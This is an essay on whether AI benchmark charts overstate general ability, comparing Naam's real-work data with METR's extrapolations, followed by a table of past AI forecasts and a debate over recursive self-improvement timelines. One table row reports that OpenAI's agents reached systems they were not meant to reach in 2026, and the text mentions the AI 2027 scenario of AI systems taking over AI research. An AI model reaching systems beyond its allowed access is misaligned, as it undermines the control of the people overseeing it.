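If a model passes every test in a collection, the tests are too easy for it, but it may still lack general intelligence because the collection may have left out tasks it can't do. Test designers prefer tasks that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on those same tasks, so scores could overstate general ability for years without anyone cheating.

Ramez Naam thinks this has happened. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the charts with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He also finds that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time in its internal work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

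Naam's data have the advantage of coming from real work, but they may have their own bias. As models improve, people give them harder and vaguer jobs, which could hold down the success rate. He also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail.

People's impressions of their own productivity are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up progress. In informal polls in October, some of Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR's own estimate, that progress is nearly twice as fast, is much lower but still large. It also relies on tasks that are easy to check.

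So the tests are good evidence of rapid improvement on well-defined work, but weaker evidence about other work. If models keep improving as they are now, they could come to do all checkable work better than anyone and still be poor at choosing what to work on. Their judgement may also improve later, as people find ways to check it.

### How forecasts have fared

Optimists have a long record of being too early. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. A few years later Marvin Minsky said that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

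Sceptics have often been wrong about particular tasks. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that no one could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play table tennis. In 2024 a DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against human players.

| Forecast or warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any human work within 20 years | They still can't |
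| McDermott, 1984: AI funding might collapse within about five years | A second AI winter began in the late 1980s |
| Shane Legg, 2008: AI passes human level in the mid-2020s | True only on the looser definitions |
| *Business Insider*, 2016: 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 | Far too early, though driverless taxis now carry passengers |
| Mitchell, 2021: the cycle of springs and winters will probably continue | No new winter by November 2026 |
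| Sublime, 2024: networks can't reach systems they were not meant to reach | OpenAI's agents did in 2026 |

These forecasts are well known and not a fair sample. Among them, optimists tended to be wrong about dates, and sceptics about which tasks machines would be unable to do. McDermott did better by predicting how investors would react to disappointment, which didn't require a view on what machines could eventually do.

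Forecasts moved in both directions during 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says METR's report on Anthropic led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. He writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Naam thinks forecasters should instead expect advanced AI later, because *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the tasks that models can do in real companies.

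Mowshowitz and Naam are measuring different things, so both could be right about the past year. They disagree more directly about the next one. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, while Naam expects the gap between charts and real work to keep growing. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.
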